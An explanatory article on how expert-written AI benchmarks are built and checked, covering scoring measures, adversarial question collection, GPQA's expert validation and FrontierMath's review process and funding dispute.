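# Building difficult AI benchmarks from small communities of specialists

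## What an expert-written benchmark is and why a small pool makes it hard to build

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run different models (the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) on the same set and compare the scores. Many benchmarks take their questions from textbooks, school examinations or the web. An expert-written benchmark consists of new questions by people who work in a field. At research level, perhaps only a few dozen or a few hundred people can write such a question or check its answer, so these benchmarks are small. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) has 50 problems in condensed matter theory, the physics of how large numbers of particles behave together. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics questions from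 49 mathematicians, with most of the questions collected during a three-day workshop.

Benchmark builders turn to specialists because the best models can score so high on easier questions that the benchmark no longer separates them. This is called saturation, and it can happen quickly. In May 2026 the strongest model solved 44 of the Leipzig questions in a single attempt. In late September, with web search and code execution switched on, the top four configurations solved 91, 91, 90 and 88. Some of that rise may come from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The Leipzig questions, but not their answers, became public in June, before any model in the September round was released.

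A human baseline is the score of people who take the same test under stated conditions, and it helps readers judge what such numbers mean. It is measured, unlike a question writer's expectation that, say, a strong graduate student should get the question right.

### One item and its three parts

An item is one question in a benchmark, together with a reference answer (the answer stored as correct) and a grading rule. PHYBench, a set of physics problems up to Olympiad level, includes this short item. Three identical balls touch one another on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top. Each ball weighs $P$. What is the tension $T$ in the rope?

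The reference answer is $T = \sqrt{6}P/18$. The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the top ball presses on each lower ball with a force $P/\sqrt{6}$. The horizontal part of that force, $P/(3\sqrt{2})$, pushes the lower ball outwards, and the rope pulls it back with $\sqrt{3}\,T$. Equating the two gives $T = P/(3\sqrt{6})$. Multiplying top and bottom by $\sqrt{6}$ turns this into the reference answer.

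OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, but PHYBench's grading program gave the answer a score of zero. The program computes an "expression edit distance" between the model's formula and the stored one.

The rope problem comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which audits six physics benchmarks and sorts apparent model failures into three kinds. The rope problem is a grader error, meaning that the item is sound and the model is right, but the scoring program or judging model marks the answer wrong. A benchmark error is a fault in the item, such as a wrong reference answer, an ambiguity or a missing assumption. One item in the audit requires choosing an electron's time of flight from 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds, but gives no distance, speed or timing to determine it. The reference answer is 33. A model error is a wrong answer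 to a sound item. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol had to find the sum of three symmetry factors in a particle-physics problem. In all four attempts, it correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128 but reported the sum of their reciprocals.

A raw score combines these, although only model errors are evidence about the model. A faulty reference answer could also reward a wrong response, which is harder to catch. For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues sent out for review only questions on which every audited attempt had failed, so the review could not detect undeserved credit.

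### Counting attempts

Models give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a score depends on how many attempts the tester allows and how they combine the results. Pass@1 is the share of questions a model solves in one attempt. Mean@k averages that share over k attempts, which estimates the same thing with less noise. Pass@k is the share of questions the model solves at least once in k attempts.

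Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k in the paper on Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. Their estimator, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) sets out, starts from $n$ attempts at an item, of which $c$ are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all items. If a model is right in 3 of 20 attempts at an item, its average on that item is 15%, but its pass@4 is $1 - 2380/4845$, or about 51%. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the same model on the same prompt.

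The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each attempted every Leipzig question 20 times. Gemini was right in 406 of 2,000 runs and Claude in 294, so Gemini leads on mean@20, by 20% to 15%. But Claude solved 44 questions at least once and Gemini solved 40, so Claude leads on pass@20.

### From invitation to score

Benchmark builders usually recruit specialists, brief them, have them write questions, try the questions on models, review and revise them, accept the final set, keep it private, and then grade models' answers. Projects often return to earlier steps along the way.

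Three organisers led recruitment for the Leipzig set, inviting contributors and not paying them for their questions. They gave contributors written guidelines, which required each question to have a unique, well-defined answer that could not be guessed. The difficulty could not come from computation alone, and the solution could not rely on unpublished work. Many contributors disliked this last rule because it kept them away from their current research. For CritPt, a set of 71 research-style physics challenges, *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes an introductory conversation of at least an hour with each physicist, covering language models and what makes a usable question.

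The specialist then writes the question, the reference answer, and usually a worked solution. In Leipzig, the worked solution was meant to make the author think through the derivation and wasn't used for scoring. In several cases it exposed a mistake.

Next, AI models attempt the draft item. A model filter is a rule that admits an item only if named models fail it. The Leipzig filter was mild, letting an item proceed if at most three of five models solved it. Iteration against models goes further, because the author keeps rewriting an item after seeing the models' answers, until they fail. The two practices overlap. Many Leipzig contributors kept revising their questions, and sometimes their answers, after an item had passed the filter, because they had learned something from the models' replies.

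Selecting items that models fail also tends to select broken items, because models reliably fail those too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, warns that when a strong model scores 0% over many attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task. The guide also says that two domain experts, working independently, should agree on whether a response to a sound task passes.

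So the item needs peer review, in which another specialist checks it before it is accepted. Zhu and colleagues report that each challenge went through at least three rounds of revision between its author and the coordinators, and up to ten for the most complex, before researchers in closely related areas reviewed it. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from professionals' software workflows, an expert committee oversees a final check before an item is accepted.

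Accepted questions can still contain errors. All the Leipzig contributors could read one another's questions and the models' answers to them, but a review by language models after the workshop still flagged 16 possible mathematical problems. The question writers revised 12 questions, mostly in small ways, and the project dropped 3. Later testing led to 4 more corrected answers, 3 of which GPT-5.5 Pro had already given.

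Keeping part of a benchmark private helps guard against contamination. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, with 196 remedies, including withholding the reference answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also recommends keeping questions, answers or both private. But withholding answers makes a benchmark harder to audit. Zhu and colleagues withhold the answers to 70 of their 71 challenges, so the reviewers in Ansari and colleagues' audit had to solve each challenge from scratch.

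The last step is grading. A program that compares answers is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, as with the rope. A language model judge handles such variation better, but somebody has to calibrate it against human graders. Human experts are the standard for both methods, but they are slow and expensive. For answers longer than a number or a formula, a human or model judge usually works from a rubric, a list of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each.

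### What changes when the pool is small

Pan and colleagues note that ordinary crowdsourcing fails in such fields because only small communities have the expertise. The same specialists therefore have to both write and review the items, and reviewing leaves them less time to write.

Few of these specialists can check any given item. Ansari and colleagues had a team of physicists but could review only 56 of the 70 CritPt challenges because they lacked reviewers in the right subfields. Each CritPt and CMT-Benchmark question went to a single reviewer. The other four benchmarks in the audit give some idea of how reliable one reviewer is. Two physics PhD students independently labelled 196 of the rejected questions from those benchmarks and disagreed on 56, or 29%. At least one label was wrong in each disagreement, so at least 56 of the 392 labels were wrong, about one in seven. Most of the disagreements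 were about whether the item or the grader was at fault, and only 22 were about whether the model had erred. The sample also consisted of contested cases, and a professor checking a routine item may well do better. With only one reviewer per item, however, disagreements can't be measured, so the error rate remains unknown.

In a field of fifty people, colleagues also know each other, so a reviewer can often guess who wrote an item, and rejecting it is socially awkward. Shared training may be a bigger problem than politeness. One CritPt challenge asks for the ground-state energy of a well-known magnetic model without writing out its energy formula. Two common conventions for that formula give energies that differ by a factor of four. A specialist who always uses one of them will assume it without noticing the ambiguity, and so will a reviewer with the same training.

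The same people also work on different benchmarks. Di Luo, of the University of California, Los Angeles, is an author of both CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. *COMPOSITE-Stem* (2026), another expert-written science benchmark, drew almost all its contributors from people already vetted by earlier projects such as Humanity's Last Exam, and it had no full external audit. When benchmarks that share contributors give similar results for a model, that is somewhat weaker evidence than similar results from two unconnected groups.

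Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* that building a benchmark takes four kinds of expertise that one person almost never has. Their example is a test of how well a system picks out medical terms in Mexican health records. A practising clinician knows which answers are correct. A machine-learning engineer turns that judgement into a data format and a scoring function, a statistician chooses a representative sample of cases, and a software developer makes the test run reliably. Clinicians usually lack the other three skills, so their knowledge never reaches a benchmark. Daniel and colleagues call this the "Access Problem" and consider it the main limit on the supply of benchmarks in Latin America.

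The position paper by Daniel and colleagues supports their own platform and contains no measurements. Their diagnosis is still plausible, and other projects have designed around the same obstacle. Pan and colleagues gave their contributors a spreadsheet extension that tested whether the grading program could read an answer. In *Agents' Last Exam*, the expert specifies the task and a separate stage of the pipeline turns it into a runnable test. Daniel and colleagues argue that spending on the other three skills cannot help until domain experts can build benchmarks directly, and they want tools that make this possible. That seems too strong if an engineer can work alongside the expert, though this arrangement also takes up the expert's scarce time.

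### A capacity example

Suppose twenty specialists each give 40 hours, 800 in total, and writing an item takes 8 hours, including trying it on models. If $m$ reviewers each spend $r$ hours on every item, the group can finish $800/(8 + mr)$ items, or 100 with no review.

| Hours per review | Items with one reviewer | Items with two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 66 |
| 8 | 50 | 33 |

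The review time in the top row comes from *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), where experts inspecting machine-generated questions in machine learning and finance averaged about 24 minutes each. At that speed, adding a second reviewer barely reduces the number of items. The bottom row is for a reviewer who solves the problem independently and needs as long as the author did, which is closer to what a research-level item requires. In that case, adding a second reviewer shrinks the benchmark by a third. Even that row may be too optimistic, because Zhu and colleagues estimate that one CritPt challenge took more than 40 hours of expert effort, and at that rate the group would produce at most 20 items. All the figures also assume that no drafts are rejected. If reviewers reject a quarter, the figures in the middle row fall to 60 and 50.

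Reviewing is limited by expertise as well as by hours, but the table assumes anyone can review any item. Suppose the twenty specialists work in five subfields of four people each. An item then has three possible reviewers instead of nineteen. With 80 items and one reviewer per item, each specialist writes four and reviews four. If the work is spread evenly, everyone in a subfield reviews items by the same three colleagues whose reviews they are waiting for. In a subfield of two, each author has only one possible reviewer, however many hours are budgeted.

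## 2020 to 2023: from crowd workers to paid specialists

The first people to write questions against a live model were crowd workers, who did short online tasks for small fees and had no specialist training. GLUE, a popular test of language understanding, had saturated within a year, and researchers wanted tests that would last longer. They paid crowd workers to write questions that a model answered on the spot, and they put the ones it got wrong into the benchmark. Researchers call this adversarial data collection.

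### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and gave each one a passage and one of the three labels. The worker had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but the model would get wrong. After each try, the worker saw the probability the model gave to each label, and kept going until the model failed or the tries ran out (five in the first round, ten after that). Workers earned a bonus for fooling the model only if other people confirmed the label.

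One passage defined melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. A worker assigned the label "definitely incorrect" wrote that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, and the model labelled this statement correct. Two other workers then labelled the passage and statement. The item would have passed if both had agreed with the writer, but one chose "neither", so a third worker broke the tie in the writer's favour. Nie and colleagues threw out items that stayed in dispute.

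After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the questions collected so far, and the workers then tried to make that model fail. The first target was BERT, a Google language model from 2018. From the second round on, the workers faced several versions of RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT. The versions differed only in their random starting points, and the software picked one at random each turn so that nobody could exploit the quirks of a single version.

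| Round | Model under attack | Test items | Written examples that were confirmed model errors | Mean tries per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 1,000 | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa, several copies | 1,000 | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 1,200 | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The rate rose slightly in round 3 because that round added new kinds of passages, such as fiction and court transcripts. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell again, to 6.9%.

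BERT scored zero on the first test set because it contains only questions that BERT got wrong. A RoBERTa model with the same training data scored 48%. Some of that gap must come from RoBERTa being the better model, but BERT's zero doesn't show how much.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform with four tasks: NLI, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. *Dynatask* (2022) later opened the platform to any task and let task owners revise their benchmarks as models saturated them. For hate speech, Kiela and colleagues had already replaced the open crowd with analysts they hired and trained. They also predicted that linguists who knew where models tend to fail would become essential, because ordinary workers were finding it harder to fool the models. An Adversarial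 NLI item cost about $1 to write and check, compared with 50 to 64 cents for items in two older NLI datasets.

### What the critics found

A test set made from one model's failures may be unfair to that model. Phang, Chen and colleagues tested this with 18 models and four existing datasets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used the AFLite algorithm, which trains simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the questions, removes the questions the classifiers get right, and repeats. The remaining questions are hard for that model. They used each of the 18 models in turn as the adversary (the model whose representations guide the filtering), then scored all 18 on every filtered set.

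The filtered sets were harder. On one NLI dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none beat 45% after the strongest model was used to filter it. But the ranking of the models changed with the model used for filtering, and almost every model dropped several places on the set filtered by its own base model. Some of the changes in rank are noise, because small differences swap ranks easily when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, but noise doesn't explain why models repeatedly ranked lower on the sets their own base models had filtered.

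For two of the datasets, Phang and colleagues also had labels from five crowd workers on every question. The stronger the adversary model, the less those workers had agreed on the questions that remained after filtering. Those questions might have been hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the researchers couldn't tell which from the experiment, though filtering with any model tends to leave a higher share of faulty questions.

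Nearly all of this evidence concerns filtering existing questions. There was less evidence about questions that people write against a live model, because writers had targeted only two of the 18 models in the available datasets. One of them, RoBERTa, scored well below chance on the Adversarial NLI rounds aimed at it, while most other models scored around chance.

A randomised experiment provides better evidence on live writing. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool another model, ELECTRA, or questions with no model present. Everyone wrote questions in sets of five, each set based on the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. The base pay was 75 cents a set. Workers facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question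 that fooled it, so fooling it with all five doubled their pay. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000, and 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions.

Because the groups were assigned at random, differences between their questions must come from the model's presence and the bonus for fooling it. Of 1,130 questions written without a model, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 of 1,130 that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates and names, and workers who noticed stopped asking about them. A benchmark built this way contains less of what the target model does well, which matters if the score is supposed to measure general reading ability.

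Kaushik and colleagues, who were mainly interested in training, trained models on each group's questions and tested them on 12 outside datasets. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones. On a biomedical dataset, for instance, it gave exactly the right answer 35% of the time after training on ordinary questions, compared with 24% after training on questions that had fooled BERT. Training on adversarial questions usually gave better results on adversarial test sets. These findings are only indirect evidence about benchmarks, but they suggest that questions written to beat a model resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary questions.

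In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued that collecting questions that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. The resulting test can leave out skills that the task needs because the model used to select the questions has already mastered them. It also favors models that make different mistakes from that model, even if they are no more accurate overall. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the benchmark keeps only the 100 questions that the first model missed, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%. Bowman and Dahl wanted larger ordinary test sets with more carefully checked labels.

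Bowman and Dahl also had doubts about expert-written questions. Researchers who write the tests for their own systems control what those systems are tested on, and they may lean towards phenomena that experts already find interesting. For everyday language, Bowman and Dahl thought most of the work needed no expertise beyond fluency.

The Dynabench paper replied to such objections. The two camps overlapped, since Kaushik co-wrote that paper and Kiela co-wrote the randomised study. Kiela and colleagues accepted that the questions could depend too much on the target model, and proposed attacking a mixture of different models, as their fourth NLI round did with two. They also accepted the risk of unnatural questions, and recommended testing on all earlier rounds and on good ordinary test sets alongside the newest round. They conceded that they could guarantee nothing about models that did not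 yet exist. They still thought worst-case performance was worth measuring, because people may put these systems to critical uses, and they hoped that longer-lasting benchmarks would justify the extra cost.

Using a mixture of models to build an adversarial set makes it fairer, but as Phang and colleagues pointed out, it doesn't reduce the tendency to select examples with contested labels. Anyone who advises running ordinary tests alongside an adversarial set accepts much of the critics' case, because the advice implies that the adversarial set shouldn't be used alone to rank models.

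### How GPQA's authors hired, paid and checked

Both sides of this argument could assume that an ordinary reader was able to check the answer. That is true of questions about melee weapons but not of questions about quantum channels. In 2023 David Rein and seven co-authors, including Bowman, released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Bowman's old worry about researchers setting tests for their own systems applied less here because working scientists wrote the questions, though they still decided which parts of their fields to ask about.

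Rein and colleagues used the freelancing site Upwork to hire question writers who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field. Writers earned bonuses when other experts answered their questions correctly, which discouraged obscure or faulty questions, and when non-experts got them wrong, which discouraged easy ones.

Each question then went through the same sequence:

1. An expert in the same field answered it and commented on it.
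2. The writer revised it, once.
3. A second expert answered the revised version.
4. Three non-experts, skilled people from other fields, tried it with unrestricted access to the web.

One of the authors describes the costs in a New York University (NYU) blog post. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour. Writing a question took about 30 minutes, each expert check 15 and each non-expert check 20, for a total of two hours, or roughly $200 a question. These figures are rounded, and the non-experts actually spent more than 35 minutes per question, partly because they earned large bonuses for correct answers. The whole project cost about $120,000, excluding the author's own salary. That is about $600 for each of the 198 questions that most people now use, several hundred times the cost of an Adversarial NLI item.

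GPQA used no AI model to select its questions, so the selection did not disadvantage a model by using it as the adversary. Non-experts screened out questions that were too easy, as a model does in a model filter, and experts checked for faulty ones.

The standard GPQA set has 448 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which tests on GPQA, reports that the non-experts scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, and that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA was released.

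Expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time across all the questions collected, before filtering. Rein and colleagues read the validators' comments on the other 35% and found that in a quarter of those cases, the validator had admitted or described their own mistake. Counting these "clear mistakes" as agreement raises the rate to 74%.

GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 GPQA questions. A question qualified if both expert validators answered correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. In either case, most of the non-experts also had to answer incorrectly.

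The 65% therefore describes the complete collection. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that tracks current models, prints it beside a description of the 198 Diamond questions, which could lead readers to wrongly compare it with models' Diamond scores. The validators' accuracy on Diamond can't serve as a human baseline either. It is high by construction, because questions were selected for Diamond based on whether the validators answered them correctly, so a fair baseline would need new experts.

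### What agreement between experts proves

When two specialist validators independently choose the writer's reference answer, that is good evidence that the question has a definite answer and that the reference answer is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how they could have agreed by mistake. If the reference answer is wrong, two validators guessing blindly among four options would both match it one time in sixteen, but two who share the writer's misconception would match it nearly every time. Adding a third from the same background wouldn't help much. Multiple-choice questions can also weaken the evidence because they let validators work backwards from the options instead of solving the problem.

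The NYU post describes one such case, a GPQA question that asks for the Kraus representation of a noisy quantum state. A Kraus representation is a way of writing what a noise process does to a quantum system. The question's wording is wrong because Kraus operators belong to channels, not states, and one of the formulas also contains an error. The first validator blamed a wrong answer on carelessness, noted that elimination would have led to the right option, and said they liked the question a lot. The second validator spotted the faulty wording, but the only round of revision was already over, so the wording stayed. A physicist who later wrote to the author could still tell that the option marked correct was right, because only it satisfied the general rules that Kraus operators obey.

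So experts can agree on the answer to a question that contains a mistake. The discount for clear mistakes has a related weakness. Validators can admit an error only once they know the writer's answer, and some will defer to a confident explanation even when their own answer was defensible. It is hard to tell from the comments alone how often this happened and how often validators really had made a mistake.

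The author estimates that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions are objectively correct, probably near the top of that range, but describes this as an intuition rather than a measurement. The author also suggests using expert agreement as a ceiling. Gains up to that ceiling show that a model knows more science, while gains beyond it increasingly show that the model is better at predicting question writers' mistakes. For Diamond, the author thinks it reasonable to treat scores well above 74% as still measuring scientific knowledge.

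### GPQA in 2026

Models now score well above 74%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May. The testing company Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models. The final table on its *GPQA Diamond* page, from September 2026, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and xAI's Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. The gap between first and second is half a question. Artificial Analysis lists a higher score, 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

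At 96.3%, the model disagrees with the reference answers on about seven of Diamond's 198 questions. Diamond therefore has at most roughly seven wrong reference answers, unless models reproduce the writers' mistakes. They might do so because the mistakes are predictable, or because the models were trained on the questions, which have been public since 2023.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) needed trustworthy science solutions for research on supervising AI. For *FindTheFlaws*, they had 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs, go through all of GPQA Diamond. The researchers marked seven questions as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question writers. On several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had already expressed doubt about the answer, but the question had still qualified for Diamond.

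A model marked wrong on exactly those seven questions and right on the other 191 would score 96.5%. That is very close to the best score so far, but it doesn't show that the top models have solved every sound question in the set, because the questions they miss may not be these seven. The true number of flawed questions could also be higher or lower than seven. The specialists reviewed a worked solution instead of solving each problem from scratch, so they may have missed errors, and in some of the seven disputes the original writer may have been right.

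Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for suspicious questions without using specialists. They collected answers from 114 models to seven benchmarks and checked whether stronger models matched each question's reference answer more or less often than weaker ones. Stronger models should do better on a sound question, so when they do worse, the reference answer may be wrong. Across the seven benchmarks, 81% of the questions flagged this way were mislabelled or had no single best answer.

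The method flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions analyzed. Land and Bikel count all six as false alarms because they had decided in advance to treat every GPQA reference answer as correct, judging that people outside these fields could not reliably decide which answer was right. They attribute the six flags to the stronger models choosing GPQA's wrong options, which are plausible by design.

That may be true of some questions, but the two with the strongest signal look like matters of judgement. One asks what a team should do before computer modelling of a newly discovered drug molecule. The reference answer is to combine predictions with early laboratory tests, while the stronger models tend to choose analysing every form of the molecule and prioritising the likeliest. The other asks which of four data problems in genomics are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors. The reference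 answer lists two, and the stronger models add a third. A specialist could defend either answer to each question. Two validators who happened to share the question writer's view would have been enough to get them into Diamond.

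## 2024: FrontierMath and peer review by invited mathematicians

Mathematics looks like a safer subject for an expert-written benchmark than drug discovery or genomics, because mathematicians who disagree about an answer can usually work out who is wrong, and a computer can often check the result. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems from across modern mathematics. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that more than 60 mathematicians had worked on the benchmark, including professors, Fields Medal winners and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. None of the six models they tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

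### Pay, rules and ratings

Epoch AI looked for some of its question writers through an open advertisement, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, which doesn't name the benchmark but fits FrontierMath. Applicants needed PhD-level mathematics and some skill in Python. A full-time writer would get $2,000 a month plus $300 to $1,000 per question, depending on difficulty, and Epoch expected the total to be about $10,000 a month. To earn that much, a writer would have to deliver 8 to 27 questions a month, or one every one to three working days. GPQA paid about $200 per question for both writing and checking.

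GPQA's writers also earned a bonus when other experts reached the same answer. Epoch's advertised bonus depended only on the number and difficulty of the questions a writer delivered, so the reviewers had to catch mistakes.

A FrontierMath problem had to be new, and a program had to be able to check its answer, which could be a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression, for example. Someone who hadn't done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Authors also had to keep their questions off services such as Slack and Google Drive, so that no company would store them and later train a model on them. Each published item has a problem, a worked solution, and labels for difficulty, subject and technique.

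Models can run Python code while they work on a problem. A model submits its answer as a short Python function, and Epoch's program compares the function's output with the stored answer. This should prevent most failures like the one with the rope problem, because a computer-algebra program treats $1/(3\sqrt{6})$ and $\sqrt{6}/18$ as the same number.

Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* describes a thread in which Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, explained that each problem is rated for difficulty on three scales. One is background, which runs from what a strong high-school student knows to specialised research knowledge. Another is creativity, measured in estimated hours of an expert's time. Epoch also sorts the problems into tiers, and Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level.

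### One problem, from the idea to the number

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* has five sample items, one from each fifth of the difficulty range. The "medium" item starts from a sequence $a_n$ whose first four terms, $a_0$ to $a_3$, are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each later term is the sum of four products: 198130309625 times the term just before it, 354973292077 times the term two places back, −427761277677 times the term three places back, and 370639957 times the term four places back.

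The task is to find the smallest prime $p$ that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 and for which $n \mapsto a_n$ extends to a continuous function on the $p$-adic integers.

In $p$-adic arithmetic, two whole numbers are close when a high power of $p$ divides their difference. A continuous function has to send close inputs to close outputs. When $p = 5$, the numbers 5, 25, 125 and so on get closer and closer to 0, so the function's values at these numbers have to approach its value at 0. The function $6^n$ meets this condition because 6 leaves remainder 1 on division by 5, which means that ever higher powers of 5 divide $6^5 - 1$, $6^{25} - 1$ and so on. The function $2^n$ does not, because $2^5$, $2^{25}$ and the rest all leave remainder 2 on division by 5, while $2^0$ is 1.

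The research idea, from the Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem about such sequences, is to write $a_n$ as a sum of four terms of the form $c\,\alpha^n$, each with its own $c$ and $\alpha$. The four $\alpha$ are the roots of a polynomial whose coefficients come from the four multipliers. These roots are not whole numbers, but the same rule applies in a larger number system, and the sequence extends continuously when every root is congruent to 1 (the equivalent of leaving remainder 1).

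If all four roots are congruent to 1 modulo $p$, so is their product, which is $-370639957$. So $p$ divides $370639958 = 2 \cdot 13 \cdot 1453 \cdot 9811$, and of these primes only 1453 and 9811 leave remainder 4 when divided by 7. The sum of the roots, 198130309625, must be congruent to 4, so $p$ also divides $198130309621 = 37 \cdot 673 \cdot 811 \cdot 9811$. Only 9811 is in both lists. The polynomial becomes $(x-1)^4$ modulo 9811, which confirms that all four roots are congruent to 1, so the answer is 9811.

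A blind guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, even though the answer is a small number for a benchmark that is supposed to resist guessing, because about 200 primes below 10,000 leave remainder 4 when divided by 7. A hasty computer experiment also gives the wrong answer. The obvious experiment is to try the candidate primes in order and check the remainders when $a_n$ is divided by $p$. The first candidate, 11, seems to work because $a_n$ and $n$ leave the same remainder for every $n$. Only the remainders on division by 121 show that it fails.

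A solver who only suspects that the roots must all be congruent to 1 can take an easier route, though, and have a program test this for one prime after another until it stops at 9811. The solver can submit that answer without proving that the smaller primes fail. Epoch's own solution proves this only in the simplest case and describes the general case as similar, "with some care".

### Review and the estimate of one in twenty

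Other mathematicians checked each problem for correctness, ambiguity and guessability, and reviewed its difficulty rating. According to the job advertisement, question authors were expected to review one another's work. Epoch arranged second reviews of a random subsample, and about 1 in 20 of those problems had an error that needed correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this with the error rates of other major machine-learning benchmarks, and said they were expanding the expert review and the rewards for reporting errors.

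The announcement doesn't give the size of the subsample, so readers can't tell how precise the figure is. One faulty problem in 20 and five in 100 both come to 5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate reaches about 25% in the first case and about 11% in the second.

Even with a large sample, a second review counts only the errors that the second reviewer notices. If second reviewers find errors in 5% of problems but notice only half of those the first review missed, the true rate is 10%. FrontierMath's true error rate was evidently far higher than the estimate, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announces an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

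Epoch chose the sample problems to represent the benchmark, but three readers found errors in the code and solution for the easiest one, which asks for the number of points on a curve. The corrected solution still prints 215 where the argument needs 125, an error that doesn't affect the answer but that everyone who had checked the page missed.

### Who paid for the problems and who could see them

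OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on 20 December 2024 with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. No earlier model had scored above 2%. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support; the four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. The contractor complained that nobody had actively told the mathematicians writing the problems who was paying. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided even e-mailing about the problems. The contractor thought most of them believed the questions would stay private and only Epoch would run the test.

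Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that this had been a mistake. The contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funding source or OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, without naming it, but hadn't done so systematically. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions, except for a planned set of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

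The statement also conceded that the contract hadn't stopped Epoch from telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor. So the contract explains why the mathematicians weren't told OpenAI's name, but not why many of them weren't told there was a sponsor.

OpenAI's access to the problems also raised the question of whether o3's score was reliable. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Commenters on LessWrong, including one of the contributors, asked how anyone could check such a promise. Others pointed out that a company can benefit without training on the questions, by running the benchmark on many experimental models and keeping the changes that raise the score.

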